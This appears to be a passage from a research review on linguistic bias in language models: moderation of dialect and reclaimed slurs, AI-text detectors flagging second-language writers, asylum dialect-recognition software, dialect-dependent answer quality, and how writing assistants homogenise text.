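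*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports more reassuring results. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short hateful and harmless sentences. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95 percent. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged as hateful 10.4 percent of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6 percent for any other group. But the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points when Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Of the model's 13 false positives about Black people, 8 contained reclaimed slurs.

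These results don't contradict Törnberg's, because HateCheck varies the group a sentence is about, not the dialect it is written in. A moderator could treat sentences about Black people fairly and still be unfair to people who write in AAE.

#### Flagging too much and too little

Making an automated moderator more lenient reduces false accusations, but it can leave people unprotected from abuse. Many systems already make both kinds of error. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services too often flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. They also missed hate speech that avoids obvious slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQ+ people.

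The balance between false positives and missed abuse varies by system and language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports tests of several open models on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and on hateful sentences without slurs or profanity. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes safety software. In English, PolyGuard flagged 61 percent of the harmless sentences and missed less than 1 percent of the hateful ones, while the larger version of Qwen3Guard flagged 26 percent and missed 9 percent. In Arabic, the same Qwen3Guard model flagged 29 percent of the harmless sentences but missed 63 percent of the hateful ones. Someone who counted only false positives would have concluded that it treated the two languages about equally. Both models were built to check requests to chatbots, and they might do better at that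 task.

### Reclaimed words

People sometimes reclaim a slur used against their group to express pride or closeness among themselves. The slur remains an insult when others use it with contempt. Sabadin and colleagues illustrate this with two HateCheck sentences, "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". A reader can tell from the wording alone which one is the insult. But a short greeting that contains a slur may be affectionate from a friend and threatening from a stranger, and a moderator that sees only the text doesn't have the information to decide which it is.

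Older systems tended to flag harmless text as abusive. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective, a moderation tool from a Google subsidiary, gave "What's up, bro!" a toxicity score of 7 percent. A greeting in African American English with the same meaning, which contained a reclaimed form of the n-word, scored 90 percent.

Asking members of the relevant community doesn't always settle the question either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people labelled posts containing a slur that their own group had reclaimed, which was either the n-word, a slur against gay men or a slur against women. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the slur against women. Perspective's scores for the first two words were closer to the answers people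 gave when they imagined that an outsider had written the post.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then compared eight language models with the majority view on each of the 300 posts. Agreement was low overall, and for the n-word it was close to or below chance for nearly every model. They conclude that the models serve Black communities worst. That may be true, but the human annotators also agreed least on the n-word. When people barely agree, their majority view is a weak standard that even a very good moderator couldn't match reliably. The result for one model, WildGuard, is harder to excuse. It flagged every post in which most annotators thought the slur was reclaimed, although it too was designed to check chatbot requests.

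Clearer instructions helped some models, but not always by making them better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. When Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of another model, ShieldGemma, saying that reclaimed language was acceptable, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses. It also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model had partly become more lenient overall.

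Giving the moderator information about the writer might work better, but it could also harm the writer. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a system that uses a person's tweet and profile to estimate how likely they are to be LGBTQ+, then uses what it has learned to decide whether a slur is reclaimed. A platform that did this would be guessing its users' sexuality, which could endanger them if the guesses leaked. It would also be more likely to silence people who keep their sexuality private.

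### AI detectors and predictable writing

Many early detectors of AI-written text relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* words:

perplexity = exp [ −(1/n) × Σ log P(word i | the words before it) ]

If the model gives each next word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their text usually has low perplexity. But someone with a limited vocabulary in a second language may also write predictably.

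In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by second-language users, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of the TOEFL essays machine-written, but only 5 percent of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays. At least one flagged 89 of the 91, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one confirmed a suspicion could have accused almost any of the writers.

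The two groups differed in age and task as well as first language, so the researchers tested the effect of wording directly. When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 percent. This is weak evidence on its own, because ChatGPT had written part of those essays. The opposite test is more convincing. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell from 61 to 12 percent, even though the essays now contained more machine-written wording.

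The same mechanism might protect AAE writers from false accusations, because language models find AAE less predictable than SAE. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) offers some indirect support. It tested four open detectors on more than 200,000 texts that varied in dialect and other characteristics. The main disparity it reports is low recall for underrepresented groups, which usually means that a detector misses more machine-written text in those groups' styles.

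#### Newer detectors

Independent tests from 2026 found very low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gave them 200 human-written texts, and neither labeled any of them as AI-written. The sample is small, so a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1.5 percent would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a much larger sample of 20,100 web pages from before machine-written text was common. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of them, while an open detector flagged 1,593, or 7.9 percent.

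The rate of false accusations also depends on how a school reads a detector's results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both commercial detectors on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, and both rarely labelled an essay "AI". But GPTZero also has a "mixed" label and gives a confidence level for each result. When the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence results as accusations, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

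These overall rates don't show the error rate for second-language users, but they do limit how high it could be. With only 2 errors in 20,100 pages, even a group that had written just 1 percent of the pages would have an error rate of at most about 1 percent in that sample, far below the 61 percent found in 2023. But web pages are often more polished than exam essays, so the best check would be to run the new detectors on essays like those Liang and colleagues used. Some detectors also still use perplexity or similar measures. Of the 13 publicly available detectors that *Style as a Confound* (2026) examines on academic writing by second-language users, 10 rely on the probabilities that language models assign to words.

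#### Why a small error rate can produce many false accusations

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 are machine-written. Its detector flags 90 percent of the machine-written essays and 1 percent of the human-written ones. That makes 450 correct flags and, among the 9,500 human-written essays, 95 false ones. About 17 percent of the accusations are then false, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1 percent of human-written essays.

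In general, if *p* is the share of essays that are machine-written, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, then:

share of accusations that are false = f(1 − p) / [ f(1 − p) + sp ]

The share of accusations that are false grows as fewer students cheat. If only 100 of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, the same detector would make 90 correct accusations and 99 false ones. The false-positive rate matters just as much. With 500 machine-written essays and the open detector's 7.9 percent error rate on web pages, the university would falsely accuse 753 students, and 63 percent of its accusations would be false. At Pangram 4's rate, it would falsely accuse about one student.

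Repeated checks add to the risk. If errors were random, a student who submitted 40 honest essays would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag at an error rate of 1 percent. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on students whose normal style looks machine-written to the detector. A second flag on such a student may look like confirmation when it is really the same mistake again. (Whether error rates should be equal across groups is a separate question about fairness.)

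### Dialect as evidence of origin

Abuse filters and AI detectors should ideally ignore a writer's language variety, but some asylum officials use dialect as evidence. If someone without papers says they are from Syria, the way they speak Arabic is relevant to whether that is true, so using it isn't necessarily linguistic bias. The danger is that an official will draw a stronger conclusion from the dialect than it supports.

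Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software to check asylum seekers' origins since 2017. The software analyses speech rather than writing, but it is the clearest example of a machine judging origin from language. Associated Press' *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017) reports that officials were worried about people from other Arab countries claiming to be Syrian. The office commissioned 1,405 language analyses from experts in 2016, up from 431 the year before.

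Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes how the system, DIAS, works. The office uses it for applicants over 14 whose identity documents are missing or suspect. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with statistical profiles of five major Arabic dialects, Dari and Persian, and gives a probability for each likely match, such as 85 percent Gulf Arabic, 10 percent Levantine and 5 percent Maghrebi. An official checks whether the result fits the applicant's account. A mismatch can lead to more pointed questions at the asylum hearing.

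#### What the accuracy figures leave out

The government reported a recognition rate for Arabic dialects of 80 percent in 2017 and 87 percent in 2023, according to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research. If the newer figure holds for honest applicants, the software will name the wrong dialect for 130 in every 1,000. Even a correct result doesn't identify an applicant's country. People speak Levantine Arabic, for example, in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan.

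An average is also a poor guide to how well the software classifies the hardest cases. Someone from a border region may mix features of two dialects, and someone who has spent years in several countries may have changed how they speak. Others may speak a minority dialect for which the software has no profile. Verfassungsblog points out that the office can't easily exclude these people in advance, because it uses the software when it doesn't know where someone is from. The office last checked its training data properly in 2023.

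When the trials began, the linguist Monika Schmid raised another objection. She told reporters that software can't distinguish a person's own choice of word or pronunciation from one prompted by an interviewer or interpreter (SiliconANGLE, 2017). Describing a picture alone should reduce this problem, though people may still adjust their speech when they know that officials are listening. A computational linguist at the centre that sells training data to the office called the approach "pretty much hopeless", according to AlgorithmWatch. These are expert opinions rather than measurements. A German university carried out an external evaluation in 2024, but its results were unpublished as of June 2026.

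#### How much the result counts

The office presents DIAS as an aid to human decisions. Deutsche Welle's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology* reports that an official at the launch called such tools "assistance systems" that show when to question someone more thoroughly. If doubts remain after the hearing, the office may ask outside linguists to analyse a new, longer recording. In one company's version, described in Quartz's *After braving death to reach Europe*, a native speaker interviews the applicant for about 20 minutes, and the analysis covers sounds, grammar and vocabulary. A person can also ask about an unexpected word, which DIAS can't do.

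But an applicant without documents may have little other evidence to challenge the software's result. Verfassungsblog reports that the office can't say exactly how much weight its officials give the result, and that it doesn't properly train them in the software's limits. Applicants can object at the hearing, but they are told little about how the software produced the result.

Germany is the only country that uses such a system in practice, though others have shown interest. Officials have demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*. Removing dialect from the assessment would discard evidence that can also support an honest applicant's account. A safer system would allow "unclear" as a result, and the office would publish error rates for each dialect and for people with mixed backgrounds. A linguist would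 also examine a longer recording before a mismatch could count against anyone.

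## What do models do to people's language when they answer or rewrite it?

Most people use language models for help, such as answering questions, drafting emails or tidying something they wrote. In experiments, models have answered questions in non-standard English slightly less accurately than the same questions in Standard American English, and written less formal drafts for people who phrase their requests tentatively. When models help people write, they also make different people's texts more alike and sometimes change the meaning. Dialect speakers disagree about whether a model should reply in their dialect.

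### Answers to different varieties

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad test, covering ten varieties of English and two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It had GPT-3.5 reply to about 50 informal messages in each variety, then counted ten of the variety's distinctive features in the messages and in the replies. Replies to SAE messages had 78 percent as many SAE features as the messages did. The figure was 72 percent for British English, 16 percent for Indian English and 3 percent for AAE.

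These figures mainly show that the model replied to everyone in SAE. Nearly all the British features it kept are also grammatical in SAE, and it mostly dropped British spelling, which appeared in 45 percent of the British messages but about 5 percent of the replies.

Replying in SAE does not necessarily harm anyone, so the researchers also asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to SAE and British English, replies to the other eight varieties scored on average 25 percent higher for demeaning content, 19 percent higher for stereotyping and 15 percent higher for condescension. They scored 9 percent lower for comprehension but 10 percent higher for respect. Replies to AAE, however, scored no worse for stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. Different people rated each variety, and the messages came from different sources,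 such as letters and Reddit posts, so some of these gaps may reflect the raters or the topics.

A polite reply can also be wrong. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used fixed grammar rules to convert three sets of multiple-choice questions into six varieties of English, and report that accuracy fell by up to 20 percent. That figure covers only questions a model had answered correctly in SAE. Its SAE score on those questions is 100 percent by definition, so any change of answer after the conversion, even a random one, counts as a drop in accuracy. The table gives the results for MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, in percentage points.

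| Model | Accuracy in SAE | AAE, all questions | AAE, only those right in SAE | Singaporean English, all questions | Singaporean English, only those right in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1 | +0.1 | −15.6 | 0.0 | −21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | −1.8 | −7.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | −2.3 | −7.7 | −2.8 | −11.2 |

Gemma lost more than a fifth of its correct answers when the questions were in Singaporean English, but it gained about as many elsewhere. It was mostly guessing, since random answers would score about 25 percent. Across the three question sets, the overall change for AAE ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 3.6, similar to the average loss of 3.1 points in Yang's experiments.

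A few grammatical forms caused much of the loss. Three rules, including the use of *y'all* and the omission of *is* or *are* before a noun, each accounted for at least 45 percent of the lost accuracy on the questions they applied to. Developers might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by training models on a few forms. But Pan and colleagues cite evidence that models lose more accuracy on AAE written by people than on AAE produced by rules. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) also reports significant drops on reasoning problems in AAE.

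Even when a model answers correctly, it may explain the answer less fully. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave simpler explanations when a question was in AAE, especially in the social sciences and humanities. The models did this without being asked, though some readers prefer simple explanations.

### Tentative requests

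Smaller differences in wording can matter too. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for work emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version used wording that earlier research associates with women, such as hedges, tag questions like *isn't it?*, *we* in place of *I*, and adjectives like *lovely*. The other used the more direct wording associated with men. The researchers then gave both versions to four older models: GPT-4 and one each from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

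The wording associated with women generally produced less formal text with shorter words and a lower reading level. The differences in reading level and word length were clearest in emails and job applications. Telling the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name made almost no difference. As in Törnberg's study of hiring judgements, an audit that only changed names would have missed the effect.

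The models only partly mirrored the style of the requests. The complexity of a request explained at most about a third of the variation in the complexity of the response, and usually much less. The requests with women-associated wording had at least seven times as many politeness markers, yet the responses to both versions were about equally polite.

This doesn't rule out other kinds of mirroring. One request began "Let's compose an email together", and the model wrote a friendly sentence to the user before the draft. An opening like that makes the whole response less formal, even if the email itself is no different.

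It is also unclear how much the difference would matter at work, where plain emails are often better. Field told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that colleagues will judge people by the text they send. In a preliminary test, a language model usually judged the responses to men-associated requests more authoritative and competent, but human colleagues might not agree. The rewritten requests also contained far more of this wording than people normally use. In a large collection of real requests, only about 5 percent contained hedges and fewer than 1 percent contained tag questions. So the average difference between women's and men's results is probably much smaller than the difference between the two versions.

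Users could write more directly, or have a model rephrase their requests first, but then they would have to work around a fault in the product. Van Koevering and Field suggest training models to write for a document's audience instead of following the tone of the request. A manager who receives a job application doesn't see how the applicant asked the model to write it.

### Continuing AAE in SAE

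Phones and email programs also suggest how to continue a user's sentence. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested which continuations six models favor after AAE, using 17,479 tweets and their Standard American English (SAE) versions. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The preference for SAE was strongest in texts with a double negative such as *ain't nobody*.

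The title goes a little further than the evidence, because the models chose between continuations and did not correct anyone's text. The comparison may also have favoured SAE. People wrote the AAE tweets, but Google's Gemini wrote the SAE versions, and language models tend to find machine-written text easier to predict. Comparing SAE and AAE texts that were both written by Gemini would show how much of the preference comes from dialect.

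The researchers then used activation steering to make the models continue in AAE more often. It works in three steps:

1. They ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts through a model and averaged the difference between its internal numbers for the two versions. This gave a direction from SAE towards AAE at each layer, or stage of processing.
2. They scrambled the AAE features in some texts and restored the original numbers one layer at a time. This identified the four layers that did most to make the model prefer AAE after AAE.
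3. While the model ran, they shifted its numbers at those four layers in the AAE direction.

The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE text, in percent.

| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
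| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering raised the share of AAE choices after AAE texts by 18 to 24 points and changed the models' choices after SAE texts by no more than 3 points. But the steered models still chose SAE after AAE between a third and half of the time. The figures before steering also vary with the sample. In the initial audit, which used a different sample from the same collection, Gemma-3 chose AAE 63 percent of the time, 20 points more than in this table. The comparison between steered and unsteered models is more reliable because both used the same sample.

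Three AAE speakers on the research team also compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which came from a steered model. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73 percent of cases and the unsteered one in 10 percent. They called the unsteered one exaggerated in 35 percent of cases and the steered one in 5 percent. Steering also made the models label tone more consistently across the two dialects. Phi-4 gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label (positive, negative or neutral) 74 percent of the time before steering and 86 percent after.

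### How writing help makes texts more alike

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha randomly assigned 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write with or without short suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

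The researchers measured the texts' similarity using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts by Indians and Americans had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier's accuracy at identifying a writer's country also fell with suggestions, from 91 to 84 percent on all the texts and from 83 to 60 percent on the emails, which mention few foods or festivals that could reveal the country.

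Some of this follows almost automatically from the design, because the same model produced about half the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42 percent in the Americans'. The evidence that Indians moved towards American style in particular is weaker. Indians who used suggestions became more similar to Americans who did not (effect size 0.22), but Americans who used suggestions also became more similar to Indians who did not (0.12). Both effects are small. The significance tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treated thousands of pairs of essays from only 118 people as independent.

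The suggestions plainly favored American culture. The model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Indian participants mostly ignored these. About 14 percent of those with suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with 13 percent of those without. The suggestions had more effect on how participants described things than on what they chose to describe. One participant writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, with suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any holiday.

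Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence. A grammar checker found no significant drop in errors when the Indian participants wrote their essays with suggestions.

#### Edits that change the meaning

Writing help can blur differences between individuals as well as cultures. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Participants who had the chatbot write much of their essay found the result less creative and less in their own voice than those without access found theirs, but were just as satisfied. Their essays were also 69 percent more likely to take no side. Participants who used the chatbot only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote much like those without access.

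Participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with. A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, sometimes telling them to make only minimal edits or to correct only the grammar. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased the number of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent.

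One student argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because their "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to correct the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. The models had also received an expert's comments on the essay's content, which may have encouraged such changes. But emotional language changed even more when the researchers left the comments out. Second-language users who ask for a grammar check are especially at risk, because they may not notice a subtle change in meaning.

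Other studies partly support these findings. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews experiments in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike, and writing with a model made argumentative essays less diverse. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting research abstracts with a language model weakened the traces of the author's first language. The paper describes this effect as an upper bound, because researchers rarely have a model rewrite a whole abstract.

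### Access to the standard, or pressure to conform?

Many second-language users use these tools to remove traces of their first language from their writing. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), five sociolinguists discuss how AI could make academic writing more democratic and also marginalise less powerful varieties of English. Both can happen at once, since the writer benefits while much of the harm may fall on other people.

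A Brazilian researcher who can't afford a copy-editor can use a language model to submit a paper in standard academic English, so a reviewer who reacts badly to unfamiliar phrasing will have nothing to react to. She may also save time, since the Indian participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues finished each task 35 percent faster with suggestions. If she refused help to preserve linguistic diversity, she would bear the consequences of a prejudice she did not create. The evidence that reviewers penalise second-language writing is thin, as Peters points out, so the tool may protect her less than she expects. But she may also want to write standard English for the same reasons as anyone else.

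The argument against rewriting with a model is that if nearly everyone did it, reviewers would see less non-standard English and become less used to reading it. They might start to treat an unusual phrase as a sign that the author hadn't bothered to run the text through a model. Writers who can't afford the tools, or who don't want a company to process their work, would then face a stricter norm. This is a prediction, and the experiments on rewriting test only its first step, that texts become more alike, not whether readers become less tolerant.

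The Diwali essays and the self-driving car edits show that current tools often replace people's examples, opinions and tone along with their grammar. Correct English doesn't require those other changes, so much depends on whether tools can provide standard grammar without making them. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that fitting suggestions to a sample of the writer's earlier work increased writers' sense of owning the text by about 0.43 points. It also led them to use slightly more of the machine's text, so a stronger sense of ownership doesn't mean the writer wrote more of it. Writers also have to hand over the sample, which raises privacy concerns.

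AI writing tools could at least report how much they change. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes training a program to recognise people from their original writing, then measuring how far its accuracy drops after an AI assistant has rewritten their messages. A developer could use this measure to compare a grammar setting with a full rewrite. But a smaller drop wouldn't always be better, since some people want to hide their style.

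Journals and employers can also change the norm without asking writers to give up help. A journal could tell reviewers to request wording changes only where the meaning is unclear, which would help authors whether or not they use a model.

### Should a model reply in the user's dialect?

A model that reads AAE but always replies in SAE may give the impression that AAE isn't good enough to reply in. Post-training may reinforce this pattern, since the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored SAE answers higher even when the prompts were in AAE. But a customer could easily feel mocked if a company's chatbot started writing to them in AAE.

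Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans what they would want in seven situations, including a customer service chat, help with work, and autocomplete for emails and text messages. For each, participants could choose SAE, AAE, automatic matching of the user's variety, a switch between the two, or no preference. SAE and the switch were the most popular choices. They preferred SAE for emails but were more open to automatic matching in text messages. Some of the preference for SAE may reflect what people think is safe after experiencing discrimination at work, and they might choose differently if AAE carried no penalty.

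The researchers also had 228 Black Americans rate continuations of AAE interviews and tweets. People wrote some of the continuations, and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral wrote the others after seeing examples of AAE. On average, raters disagreed that the models' texts were mocking, except for Llama's tweets, which scored 0.14 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The human-written tweets scored −0.79.

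Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the human texts, but it was also more conspicuous. GPT-4o-mini's interview continuations scored 1.18 for containing AAE features, while the actual speakers' scored 0.18. The real tweets scored −0.57, which means that raters on average disagreed that they contained AAE features at all. A model can apparently sound more like AAE than AAE speakers do by packing in recognisable forms, as a caricature does. The average score for mockery was low, but a user could still receive a text like the one from Mixtral, full of spellings such as *mah* and *wuz*, that one rater strongly agreed made fun of Black Americans.

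Imitation also made stereotyping worse in the older models that Fleisig and colleagues tested. When they told GPT-3.5 to match the style of a message, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9 percent. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but were rated another 18 percent higher for stereotyping. Reactions varied widely. One Nigerian speaker was glad that the model responded "like people like me", while an AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing AAE. Another pointed out that AAE speakers adjust how they talk to suit the situation, and that a chatbot can't.

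People may also want different language from an assistant than they use themselves. For *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six dialects compared two versions of replies, one written as a user might write and one in a form of the dialect meant for an assistant. They greatly preferred the assistant version in 9 to 68 percent of comparisons, depending on the dialect. Some said the user version was too informal or used grammar a model should not use. When AAE speakers rated AAE and SAE chatbots for *Finding A Voice* (2025), the results differed between text and speech.

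In interviews for *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a few Black users of AI writing tools said that support for AAE would make the tools more inclusive, while one stressed that this depends on how a tool supports it. Much of what these users might gain doesn't require the model to imitate AAE. A model that writes in SAE can still understand habitual *be*, answer a question asked in AAE as fully as the same question in SAE, and leave the user's grammar unchanged.

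A switch seems the best way to offer more than that, because it lets the user decide. Automatic matching would require the model to guess the user's dialect, and many users would take that as a guess about their race. Steering raises the same problem if a developer turns it on for everyone, but it could improve the AAE setting for those who choose it. Suggestions for a user's own messages probably need a separate setting, since someone may want AAE when texting a sister and SAE when emailing a landlord.

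## Who is harmed, and in what ways?

Linguistic bias in models can keep people out of jobs, lower their grades, spread a low opinion of how they write, get them worse answers, and lead others to disbelieve them. Tests of single decisions miss some of the harm, because people may change how they write, decide not to apply, or be rejected everywhere by the same model. Human readers are biased too, so the people affected might not be better off without the models, and few studies have examined whether they would be.

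### What is harmful, to whom and why?

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. About a third raised no apparent ethical concern, and many of these addressed only how well a system performed. Even papers with a clear motive often did not explain who would be harmed or how. Blodgett and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

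Unless researchers specify who is harmed and how, one label can cover very different problems. Researchers have used "racial bias" both for word embeddings that placed African-American names near unpleasant words and for filters that scored tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The embeddings reflect a low opinion of a group, whereas the filters may silence the person who wrote the tweet.

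Blodgett and colleagues adopt an earlier distinction between allocative and representational harm. They count worse performance for some groups as representational harm, but treating it separately is useful because a system can work poorly for people without portraying them badly.

- Allocative harm is the unfair loss of a resource or opportunity, such as a job, a loan or a grade. A second-language user suffers it if her university fails her because an AI detector flagged an essay she wrote herself.
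- Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise that it exists. Speakers of Bavarian or Low German suffer it when a model describes people who write in their dialect as uneducated.
- Worse service means that a system is less accurate or less useful for some people. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers but little labelled data for training models, and *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) found that a multilingual model conflated and distorted its dialects.

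One event can cause three kinds of harm. If a filter deletes an African American English speaker's joke as abusive, she loses her audience, the platform has labelled her ordinary language offensive, and the filter has worked less well for her than for other users.

Blodgett and colleagues found that 21 percent of the papers they examined gave allocative harm as a reason for the research, but only four papers in total tried to measure or reduce it. Many measured stereotypes and speculated about the effect on decisions such as CV screening. Newer studies by Törnberg and by Bui and colleagues come closer to measuring allocative harm, because they asked models for hiring judgements and recommendations. But no one's job depended on the answers, so the size of the harm is still largely an assumption.

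Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm matters even if nobody loses a job. Beliefs about a way of speaking easily become beliefs about its speakers, and people have long used them to justify treating those speakers as inferior. European colonisers, for example, portrayed the languages of the people they ruled as deficient. This is a good reason to object when a model's output describes a writer as sounding lazy, whether a recruiter or the writer herself reads it. The argument applies less clearly to the hidden probabilities measured by matched guise probing, because these are only a risk of harm until they affect a text or a decision.

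### Being disbelieved and being misunderstood

Philosophers use the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to someone as a knower. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes one form, in which a hearer's prejudice gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates this with Flint, Michigan, where residents complained of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water after the city changed its supply. Officials repeatedly dismissed them, and researchers later found dangerous levels of lead. Unfairly disbelieving people can also deprive others of information they need.

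Fricker's other form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or can't explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, many women struggled to explain what was wrong with how their bosses treated them. The concepts are missing because the people who needed them had little say in shaping the shared vocabulary. Kay and colleagues note that Black feminist scholars had explored similar ideas before Fricker, and that critics fault her for not fully acknowledging this.

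Someone who believes a witness less because of her accent commits a testimonial injustice. Misunderstanding a dialect fits better under the philosopher José Medina's extended account of hermeneutical injustice, which Mollema (2025) describes in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*. On this account, hermeneutical injustice can arise from how someone expresses an idea, and not only from lacking a concept for it. The transcriber in Baugh's murder case, who missed the word *ain't*, did not disbelieve the defendant, and the defendant did not lack a concept. Similarly, AAE speakers have a precise way to mark a habitual action, but they are at a disadvantage when the people with power over them don't understand it.

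Neither form of epistemic injustice covers all linguistic bias. A landlord who ignores an AAE caller's message isn't doubting anything she said, and a low hireability rating is usually a judgment of someone's ability, not their honesty. Epistemic injustice is most relevant when a decision depends on whether to believe someone, such as a student who says she wrote her own essay or an asylum seeker who says he is from Syria.

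### Three extensions to models

Kay and colleagues describe four ways in which models that generate text or images can contribute to epistemic injustice:

- A model can repeat prejudices and falsehoods that discredit people. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT reproduced the claim that grieving parents of the Parkland school shooting victims were actors.
- People can deliberately use a model to fabricate such material.
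- A model can misrepresent people whose culture it doesn't understand. The image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors from past centuries the broad smiles of modern American selfies.
- A model can give people different access to information depending on their identity or language.

The last of these, which Kay and colleagues call access injustice, is the most relevant to how people write. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than when asked in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. Kay and colleagues present the case as an injustice to speakers of languages that developers neglect. But if the lower figure is wrong, the model misinformed people who asked in Turkish, the better-supported language, and the people it wronged as witnesses were Kurds who had reported the deaths.

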